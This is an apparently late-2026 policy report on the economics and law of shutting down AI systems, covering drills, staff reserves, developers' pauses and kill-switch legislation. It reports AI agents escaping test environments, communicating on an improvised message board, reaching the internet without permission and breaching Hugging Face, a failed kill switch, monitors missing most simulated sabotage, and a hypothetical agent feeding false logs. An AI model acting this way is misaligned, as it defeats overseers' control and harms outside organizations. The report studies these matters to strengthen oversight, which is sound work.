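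Nobody knows g for work done with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing a skill in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomized experiments with 1,222 people, who did worse and gave up more easily once they lost their AI assistant. These experiments show an immediate effect, but not how skills change over months.

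Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to estimate rates of skill loss in four fields and reported that the rates differ about 25-fold. But they fitted each rate to a single measurement, and the comparison mixes a rate per lesson with a rate per month. In the same units, their figure for colonoscopy is more than 40 times their figure for flying. Their model also predicts that people would keep much more of their ability if they had to do 20% of tasks without AI, but its inputs are too uncertain for an organization to base a schedule on that prediction.

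An organization could instead start with quarterly drills and hold them less often if the results stay good, but it would need large tests to notice gradual decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* estimates that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases can show that staff are far below the required standard, but is too small to measure how much skill they have lost since the last test.

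### Can a live drill hurt customers or patients?

Live drills can hurt people, and the calculation should include that risk. If each drill has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of harm, the expected harm adds $0.2 million a year to the cost of the insurer's drills. For the drills to break even, the three warnings would then have to come every 3.8 years instead of every 4.4. With a 10% chance, they would have to come every 20 months. A hospital may reasonably refuse to weigh a patient's life this way, and it may practice with simulated patients instead, though it will learn less.

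Avoiding drills has risks too. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a site run by a security training company, recalls that his employer stopped testing its backup generator because the tests were expensive and might cause an outage. When the power failed, the generator started, but bird droppings had fouled the switch that should have connected it. The only person who could reach the generator was stuck in traffic. This is an anecdote, but large companies have had similar trouble. In 2016 a power fault hit Delta's computer network, and critical systems did not switch to their backups. Fortune (2016) reported that the airline canceled 1,600 flights in two days.

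Still, an organization that holds four live drills a year may expose customers to worse service more often than real emergencies would. It can reduce this exposure by practicing when a disruption is likely anyway. APSF's *How Do I Prepare for OR Power Failure?* describes an anesthesia department that reviewed its emergency plans when its hospital was planning electrical work that might interrupt emergency power to the operating rooms. An insurer could similarly hold a drill while its supplier's model is down for maintenance.

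### Do drills make people careless?

When stopping the AI costs little, staff will often stop it when nothing is wrong. In the example, there is a 60% chance that all three warnings were false. The three stops are still worthwhile because they cost $1.5 million and avert $8.8 million of expected harm. Each stop can also replace a drill if staff record the same measurements they would in a drill, since it gives them practice using the fallback on real work.

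Rehearsal risks making stopping cheap for the insurer but not for its customers. Perez points out that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. If each stop also costs claimants $1 million in delays, stopping for the 4% warning costs a total of $1.5 million to avert $0.8 million of expected harm. The insurer should therefore include customers' losses when it calculates C, and check after each stop whether the evidence justified stopping, even if the warning turned out to be false.

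A good fallback might also tempt managers to take more risks with the AI. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car-safety rules saved few lives because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously, though later studies of seat belts have mostly found a much smaller effect. If the insurer would otherwise receive its three warnings every two years, warnings would have to come almost three times as often before riskier use canceled out the savings from drills. But riskier use may also cause harm without any warning, which being able to stop cheaply would not prevent.

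Managers can use drills to limit this temptation. They could refuse to give the component a new power, such as approving larger payments, until staff have passed a drill with the component switched off. The insurer in the previous section found that its staff could sort only 40% of the claims its plan assumed, which is a good reason not to hand more work to the AI.

### Does a reserve of staff cancel out AI's savings?

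The $1.2 million pays for drills but not for keeping people who could otherwise leave. Suppose the component replaced 50 claims handlers who cost $100,000 each, saving $5 million a year. Keeping ten of them would give up a fifth of that saving and raise the yearly cost of being ready to $2.2 million, so the three warnings would have to come at least every 2.4 years. For many organizations, keeping staff in reserve will cost more than the drills.

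The ten could check samples of the AI's decisions, investigate suspicious claims or handle complaints. The insurer would then lose only the difference between their wages and the value of that work. Checking the AI's decisions is especially useful because it keeps them in practice and may reveal a fault.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* uses a simulation to estimate the cost of keeping staff able to find errors without automation. It compares firms whose staff use automated checkers of different quality. The firm with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so its cheapest option is to give staff no routine practice. When the checkers fail, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75% at the firm with the worst checker. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker adds about 15%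 to the best-equipped firm's costs and nothing to the other firms' costs. Although these figures are simulated, they suggest that maintaining a modest reserve of human skill can be affordable.

Staff who are out of practice can partly compensate by being more cautious. In the same simulation, flagging 20% of sound work as suspicious instead of 5% raises the share of errors they catch from 21.5% to 50.6%. An insurer could send more claims for a second opinion during a shutdown. Customers would wait longer, but the insurer would need fewer experts.

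The insurer can't wait until the emergency to train handlers, however. Suppose a long shutdown requires 20 competent handlers, a tenth of them leave each month, and recruits take four months to become useful. The insurer has to start with 28, because 27 would shrink to fewer than 20 in the fourth month.

Competition makes it harder to sustain a reserve of skilled workers. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models two identical firms whose workers can move between them. In one example, a firm that keeps its workers' skills up earns about 3% less per worker than a rival that neglects its own workers' skills and later hires people the first firm trained. So an insurer might reasonably want its competitors to face the same requirement.

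### What if no person can do the work?

A bank may use AI to screen card payments for fraud in a fraction of a second, while the customer waits at the till. No number of clerks could work that fast, so a drill in which they replace the AI would be pointless. The bank can instead limit what the AI may do, keep a second system, delay some decisions, or avoid depending on the AI.

Limits on use can work better than drills. Suppose the bank got the same three warnings as the insurer, with the same $20 million of harm at stake. If capping the size of payments cut the possible harm to $2 million, keeping the system on through all three warnings would cost $0.88 million on average, less than the insurer pays for three rehearsed stops. But the bank would have to handle larger payments some other way, and it might lose business.

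A second system could be another supplier's model or a set of fixed rules. The bank should send a small share of real payments through it every day so that engineers notice when it goes out of date. The bank can also hold some large transfers overnight so that a person has time to check them, but customers won't accept that delay at the till.

If none of these is possible, the bank should ask whether the AI is worth depending on. Suppose the AI saves $3 million a year, a stop costs $4 million, and the three warnings come every two years. The warnings would cost the bank an average of $3.4 million a year, so it would be better off without the AI. The bank can act on this most easily before launch. A bank that already depends on the AI can follow Shelby's advice to plan its exit and tell the board about the exposure in the meantime.

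### What drills leave unchanged

Drills lower C, but they don't make an organization count the harm it does to others. Suppose the insurer bears only a quarter of the $20 million. Even with drills, its threshold is 10%, so it stops only for the 30% warning. The drills then save it $1 million, and it will pay for them only if the three warnings come at least every ten months. When everyone's losses are counted, the same drills save $5.5 million and are worthwhile if the warnings come at least every 4.6 years. If the warnings come every two years, the insurer will skip drills that would benefit society, unless somebody requires the drills or pays for them.

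Drills don't detect faults. If the insurer notices only half of its warnings, the drills save only half as much. However, drills make monitoring more valuable. If a shutdown costs $4 million, the insurer would keep its system running after a warning of a 10% chance of a fault, so the warning is worth nothing to it. If drills cut the cost of a shutdown to $0.5 million, the same warning is worth $1.5 million.

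## Are AI developers ready to switch off their own models?

An AI developer can stop its models in two ways. It can withdraw a model from customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or it can halt the agents that its own staff use for coding and research. Doing one does not accomplish the other. Most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI kept for internal use only, so taking ChatGPT offline would not have stopped it.

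Withdrawing a model costs the developer revenue. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $183 million a day. Withdrawing one model briefly would cost far less than that, because many customers pay by the month and could use another Claude model in the meantime. Customers lose work too, but the developer loses money from that only if they leave or sue.

Halting internal agents slows research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI accounts for between half and all of the speed-up, Anthropic would lose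 one to two weeks of progress at the current pace by going four weeks without it. The loss could be larger at first, since engineers would have to work by hand on code that agents had written.

Developers also use models to find and fix faults in the systems that confine other models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes using the company's strongest models to look for ways out of its own test environments. If OpenAI switched off every model at once, it would lose one of its fastest ways to test a repair, so the outage might last longer. It could reduce this problem by keeping an older, better-understood model for security work, or by having enough engineers to do that work themselves.

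### What became of OpenAI's safety drills?

OpenAI (2023) promised to rehearse emergencies in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Its Preparedness team would manage "safety drills", and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, would call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how staff would respond under the pressures of the company's business and culture. Similar pressures delayed the shutdown on Claymore.

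OpenAI's leadership made the decisions about drills, though the board could overrule them. The company did not promise to publish the drill results or to practice working without its models.

Sixteen months later OpenAI backed away from it, listing "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said it was turning to a more durable approach, continuing to red-team its safeguards and assess how well they work. A yearly drill may indeed be out of date by the time the next model appears. But red-teaming doesn't test what people do when the safeguards fail, as a drill does, so a company that relies on red-teaming alone can still be unprepared.

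OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It describes the company's incident response in more detail. Staff judge an incident's severity and notify the right teams, who investigate and, if necessary, "mitigate and contain" it. The framework contains no drills and does not specify who can stop a model or on what evidence. Those details may be in OpenAI's separate incident response plan, which does not appear to be public. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the decision to put drills aside presumably still stood.

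In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the software the agents had exploited and resumed the tests. Agents were on the internet again within about two days of the rebuild and had broken into Hugging Face within a week.

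A drill could have tested this handover by giving the key warning sign to one team and the decision to another. Nobody can know whether such a drill would have changed what happened in July, or whether OpenAI would have chosen that scenario even under its 2023 policy.

### Do developers' policies cover a model that is already running?

Perez found that no developer's framework provides for halting a model already in operation. This is largely true of OpenAI's published frameworks. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But if information suggests that a released model's safeguards aren't working, OpenAI commits only to checking that information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. The phrase "mitigate and contain" in the 2026 framework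 could include a shutdown, but OpenAI does not commit to one.

Other developers also focus on what to do before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have both made such commitments. These help keep dangerous models from reaching customers, but a developer could meet all of them and still have no plan for switching off a model that thousands of companies use.

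Anthropic has gone further than the others. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed to replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not otherwise reduce the risk. It also promised exercises to prepare for incidents, including those that would require it to pause training or restrict access to a model. That version is a counterexample to Perez's finding, although Perez wrote two years later and Anthropic has since revised that version. No results from the exercises appear to be public.

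Microsoft says in its newest document that it wants its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than break the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but Microsoft's staff would still need some way to do the model's work.

### What developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI's actions after the Hugging Face attack went beyond anything in its published frameworks. It isolated the model responsible and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many research jobs involving its next model, Astra, had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI's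 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for these measures, citing early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI continued some of the work in other forms, running smaller training experiments to see how its models behaved and moving staff to security and alignment. It acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its research chief, Mark Chen, gave one indication of the continuing burden when he told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10% of its computing resources away from training, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026).

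After the first pause, another model under test reached a public chatbot on September 20 through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the company again paused training of its most advanced models and stopped all inference for its most capable ones, so nobody could run them for any purpose. This time OpenAI announced that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further red-teaming. Four weeks later, it described resuming training in an environment cut off from the internet.

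TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed in the September incident. Two months of security work after the Hugging Face attack had evidently not made the switch dependable.

OpenAI also withdrew an agent that its own staff were using and that could work on a problem for days. According to OpenAI, the agent spent an hour during one task finding a way out of its test environment so that it could upload its work to a public site. IT Brief UK reports that the company halted access, studied the failures, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then brought the model back for restricted use. The agent was still in a limited trial, so few people could have come to depend on it, and stopping it a year later might have been much harder.

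Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a narrower step than switching off the model. Researchers could presumably continue many tests with saved copies of web pages, but they would learn less about how Claude behaves on the real internet.

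| Stop | What the developer halted | What continued | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July 2026 | Two weeks of training on models for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations and security work | "Significant", but no figure |
| OpenAI, from late September 2026 | Training of its newest models and all use of the most capable | Security work and, apparently, products already on sale | About four weeks of delay, but no figure |
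| OpenAI's long-running agent | Internal access during a limited trial | Work with other models | None |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Evaluations without the live internet, and service to customers | None |

These cases show that developers will accept weeks of delay after an incident. They give much less evidence about whether a developer would stop on a weak warning. In all four, the models had already done something they shouldn't have, and by September OpenAI was also answering questions from lawmakers. The weak warnings of late May did not lead to a stop.

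### OpenAI's automatic shutdown

OpenAI has since made it harder for a warning to go unanswered. Its monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, reversing the usual bias toward leaving a system on. OpenAI was also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and planned to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

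OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told Democrats in the House of Representatives about this work. Part of it was in place by November, and OpenAI now automatically stops the training if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

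OpenAI's *Control Room*, also from November, describes a central system that can stop any research job in which a model is producing output. The output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. This is the safer way to fail, but a fault in the system could interrupt research across the company.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear the alert. An agent could therefore run for about an hour before anyone stops it, and Control Room's 35 seconds would account for only about 1% of that time. An hour may be soon enough, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a faster attack would leave less time, which is the best argument for automating the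 decision as well.

An automatic rule that stops on any unexplained alert makes sense for a single evaluation, because ending one by mistake costs little. Mistakenly interrupting the company's largest training run costs far more, and after several such interruptions managers may want to make the alarm less sensitive. They would then face the same conflict between safety and cost, but earlier and with less evidence of danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

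According to Axios, Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several models old, it described running 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. An automatic switch connected to that monitoring would not have responded to those 20 attacks, which is why the two companies' approaches need to be combined.

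### Does competition prevent developers from stopping?

A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and may lose some customers for good. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $100 million in delayed work and $300 million in business lost to rivals, and would prevent $2 billion of harm if the danger is real. The stop threshold, the probability of danger above which pausing is worth the cost, is then 20%. If its rivals paused at the same time, the developer would lose only the $100 million, and the threshold would fall to 5%.

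Stopping a model can also avert less harm when rivals keep theirs running. If another company's model would cause half of the harm anyway, a developer that stops alone averts only $1 billion, and its threshold rises to 40%. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the damage, but several developers with the same clause could still lower their standards one after another.

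Competition also affects what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the same evidence would help outsiders judge how much Anthropic now depends on its own agents.

Developers have shown some interest in slowing down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, but that such proposals deal with the pace of development and leave open how to stop a system that is already running.

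Competitive pressure has not ruled out pauses. OpenAI paused twice in three months, without any sign that its rivals had agreed to do the same. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects more pauses to be necessary as the technology develops. A company that expects to stop again has a strong reason to find out beforehand what losses stopping will cause and to reduce them.

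### The developers' case for partial stops

OpenAI has long argued for stopping as little as possible. In 2023 it called a pause in deployment or development a last resort, though one that might be necessary. Under both versions of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety. The company argues that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing what a model can do. A complete halt can also delay safety research, some of which requires running the model.

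The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack outside systems could drop more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Shutting down ChatGPT would have disrupted hundreds of millions of people while removing a comparatively small part of the danger. Chen similarly attributed the known escapes to a few models and to flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has dropped.

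But a narrow stop works only if the developer has correctly identified the cause. OpenAI's repairs in early July and in August each left agents another way out. The problem also extended beyond research models to products, since agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits during the July attack.

When the cause is unclear, a developer would do better to stop broadly and restore functions as it rules out explanations. In July, OpenAI could have kept every cybersecurity evaluation off until it understood how the agents had been communicating, though it would have lost some test results. A broad stop is realistic only if the company can manage without the models for a while, so the case for targeted stops depends partly on how disruptive developers expect a broad one to be.

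### Has any developer practiced working without its AI?

No AI developer appears to have published an account of rehearsing its work without its own models. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes automated attacks on its defenses and regular tests of its alarms, but no exercise in which staff do the agents' work. Developers may hold such exercises privately, but if so, outsiders can't tell whether the exercises are any good.

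The stops of 2026 are a poor substitute, because staff could probably still use other models during each of them. OpenAI's engineers lost access to its most capable models for several weeks in the autumn. The company could have compared how much they got done before and during those weeks, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison. Even that would have measured only the effect of losing the best models, and the Fable 5 suspension suggests this may be much smaller than the effect of losing all of them.

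Outsiders therefore don't know a developer's shutdown cost or stop threshold for its internal agents. They don't know whether engineers could keep ChatGPT or Claude running for customers without help from agents, or how many of those engineers understand the code that agents have written. They also don't know whether the person entitled to order a full stop would do so at three in the morning based on one alarm. Control Room could make the stop almost instantaneous without resolving any of these questions.

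A developer could answer some of these questions without revealing much to its rivals. It could pick a tenth of its teams at random, switch off their agents for two days, and compare those teams' output and errors with everyone else's. An outside evaluator of the kind Amodei proposed could watch the drill, check how long the decision and the restart took, and publish whether essential services kept running without disclosing the details of the research.

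## What do laws and regulators require?

An organization that never rehearses an AI shutdown is rarely breaking any law. So far, lawmakers have focused mainly on requiring organizations to be able to stop an AI system and to stop it when told. They have focused less on requiring organizations to keep the service going without the system or to rehearse the shutdown.

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and developers' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to stop one. None requires an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI. Perez says the list is probably incomplete, and it omits general financial rules, which come closest to requiring shutdown drills.

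### Being able to stop

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest requirement to build an off switch. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or dispatch ambulances. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act never defines a safe state. If an insurer's agent stops with 40 payments still queued in another program, lawyers could argue over whether that state is safe.

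This duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The home insurer in the earlier examples would probably be exempt even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling claims for damaged homes.

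The nearest American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organizations have working mechanisms for deactivating an AI system that does not perform as intended. The framework is voluntary, and an organization may adopt only part of it.

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training, and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to Perez, the bill was the first proposal to account for the downsides of shutting a model down.

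In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a national version, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would verify that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, but the bill does not require anyone to test the switch beforehand. This omission is serious because one of OpenAI's kill switches failed during a real incident in September.

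Other proposals followed that month. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, and that Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act. The sponsors quoted in the article talk about keeping control of AI, but none mentions how people would cope without AI. None of these federal bills has become law. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

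California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list it among recent kill-switch proposals. A governor's order directs state agencies, so legally binding private developers would probably still require a statute.

### Stopping when told

Only three of the seven binding instruments provide for stopping an AI system that is already running. The others mostly let officials suspend a service or end a particular use of it. Under one of Korea's laws, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a demand it cannot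 meet. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

The third instrument is the AI Act. European authorities will be able to order a company to withdraw or disable a dangerous high-risk system, but Perez notes that they have no power over the stop button. The European Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

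The duty to stop a running system falls on the organization using it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that organization to suspend a high-risk system, and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions. The starting dates for this duty are in 2027 and 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

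Article 26 makes no exception for cases where suspending a system would itself do harm. An ambulance service with a suspect dispatch system must switch it off whether or not trained dispatchers are ready to take over. However, the service judges for itself whether it has reason to suspect the system. If switching off would leave emergency calls unanswered, managers will be tempted to decide that the evidence is still too weak. A rehearsed fallback removes much of that temptation, so the duty to suspend would probably work better if organizations were also required to prepare for it.

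No American law written for AI lets an official order a running system shut down, and in June 2026 the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead. The closest rule is in a California labeling law. If a customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the developer must revoke that customer's license within 96 hours of finding out, but everyone else can keep using the system.

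H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after deciding that a serious incident has already occurred. The incident could be unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, or something that has not yet hurt anyone, such as an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, though they might learn of it only when the model is switched off.

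A developer that defies such an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so withdrawing a popular model might cost a large developer more than the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

### Why not just cut the power?

If nobody has prepared a better way to stop an AI system, officials might consider cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do so fast enough. It describes six escalating responses: monitoring the AI, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data center, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the power. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least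 precise and most expensive.

In the main example, a mid-sized company builds an agent on a licensed model and runs it in rented space at a data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the company false logs. The model's developer can't switch the agent off because the license gives the developer no control over it or the machines it runs on.

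Officials would first have to find the machines running the agent. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so many small sites could be hosting it. Cutting grid power to the right site might not stop the agent, because backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Once the backup ran out, servers belonging to other companies renting space in the building would presumably shut down too.

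The stop threshold shows how much worse this is than a prepared stop. If a stop works only with probability s, it averts s × H on average, so the threshold becomes

C / (s × H).

Suppose again that $20 million of harm is at stake. A prepared stop that costs $0.5 million and works 95% of the time is worth using if the chance of harm exceeds about 2.6%. A power cut that costs everyone in the building a total of $6 million and works half the time is worth using only if that chance exceeds 60%.

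Colgan and colleagues think a power cut might still help against a moderately dangerous system that runs on known machines and can't quickly copy itself elsewhere. But they think that if private companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They also criticize current policy proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system but not how anyone would carry out the decision.

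### Keeping the service going

American hospitals, banks and electricity companies already have to plan for emergencies. Perez examined the main continuity rules for all three and found that none requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI. A bank could presumably comply by planning to restore its AI quickly, but that plan wouldn't help if the bank needed to shut the AI down.

AI laws add little. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems "may" make them robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". NIST's framework goes a little further, recommending that organizations have contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from third parties, but it is voluntary. China's 2026 rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, require companies to plan for the end of a service and notify users before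 it closes. These steps could soften a loss like the one GPT-4o's users suffered, but they do not give anyone a way to continue their work.

H.R. 9917 comes closest among the American proposals. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations that depend on their AI to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure such as a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could consider both and still require nothing. The bill also regulates the companies that supply AI but not most of those that depend on it. A developer can offer its customers an older model, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5, but it can't provide the staff an insurer would need to handle claims without AI.

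Perez would instead put the duty on hospitals, banks and utilities. They would have to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or supplying water, and regulators would set the minimum for each industry. He would also have the supervising authority prepare to work without AI, since it may use the system it has to shut down. A minimum service would cost much less to maintain than normal service. The insurer whose staff learned to sort 2,500 of its 10,000 daily claims by hand, including all the urgent ones, might well meet such a standard.

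### Rehearsing

Financial regulators come closest to requiring shutdown drills, though they wrote their rules for technology in general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Shelby explains that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so the testing rules cover it. DORA would therefore cover the home insurer's claims component if the insurer operated in the EU, even though the component probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

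Under DORA, all but the smallest firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to the systems behind critical or important functions. The tests must include switching from the main systems to backups. At least once a year, these firms must also test every system that supports a critical or important function. Firms that authorities select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years.

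DORA also requires an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm has to identify alternatives, work out how to move to them, and test and review the plan. The requirement covers AI suppliers too, so the insurer would probably need an exit plan for the model that handles its claims, but not for one that drafts its newsletters.

British regulators ask financial firms to identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and test whether they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. These rules cover banks, insurers and larger investment firms, among others, and have been fully in force since 2025. Shelby notes that the Financial Conduct Authority has said they apply to AI. Firms must test regularly and after major changes, but the rules set no fixed interval. Banks and insurers also have to prepare exit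 plans for their most important outside suppliers, which could include an AI supplier, and test those plans as far as they can.

A firm can satisfy either regime even if it never practices working without AI. Its exit plan may replace one developer's model with another's, which would not help if both models had the same flaw. British firms may also test on paper, so a tabletop exercise can be enough. Shelby suspects that many firms, though he does not say how many, overlook AI altogether in these tests because the teams that check models for fairness and accuracy rarely share records with the teams that plan for disruption.

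| Measure | Be able to stop | Stop when told | Keep the service going | Rehearse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Required | Backup plans optional | No shutdown drill | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework | Recommended | No | Recommended for AI from others | No shutdown drill | Voluntary |
| S.B. 1047 | Required | No | Developer considers disruption | No shutdown drill | Vetoed in 2024 |
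| H.R. 9917 | Required | Required | Secretary considers backups and disruption | No shutdown drill | Not passed |
| DORA | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule | Required, but the backup may be another AI | At least yearly | In force |
| UK resilience rules | No AI-specific rule | No AI-specific rule | Required within impact tolerance | Regularly | In force |

### Should the law require drills?

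The strongest reason to require drills is that outsiders bear much of the harm when an organization doesn't shut down an AI system, so some organizations will skip drills that would benefit society. A requirement would also protect firms that train a reserve of skilled staff from competitors that save money by not training their own and later hire those staff away.

Voluntary drills are also easy to abandon. OpenAI dropped its plan for yearly safety drills after 16 months, and Hochstein's group at Netflix found that teams it had helped did not keep running outage experiments on their own. A regulator that collected results could discover problems that no single firm can see. For example, five insurers might each pass a drill by calling in the same 30 temporary claims handlers, who could not work for all five at once in a real emergency.

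A quarterly rule would burden small firms most, because a drill takes about as much planning at a small firm as at a large one. Suppose a small insurer has a twentieth of the large insurer's costs and risks, so being ready for the three warnings saves it $265,000 instead of $5.3 million. If each drill costs $50,000, four drills a year would pay for themselves only if the three warnings came at least every 16 months, compared with every 4.4 years for the large insurer. One drill a year would pay for itself if they came at least every 5.3 years, provided it kept the shutdown cost as low as four drills would. A quarterly rule could therefore be wasteful for a firm that would benefit from a yearly one.

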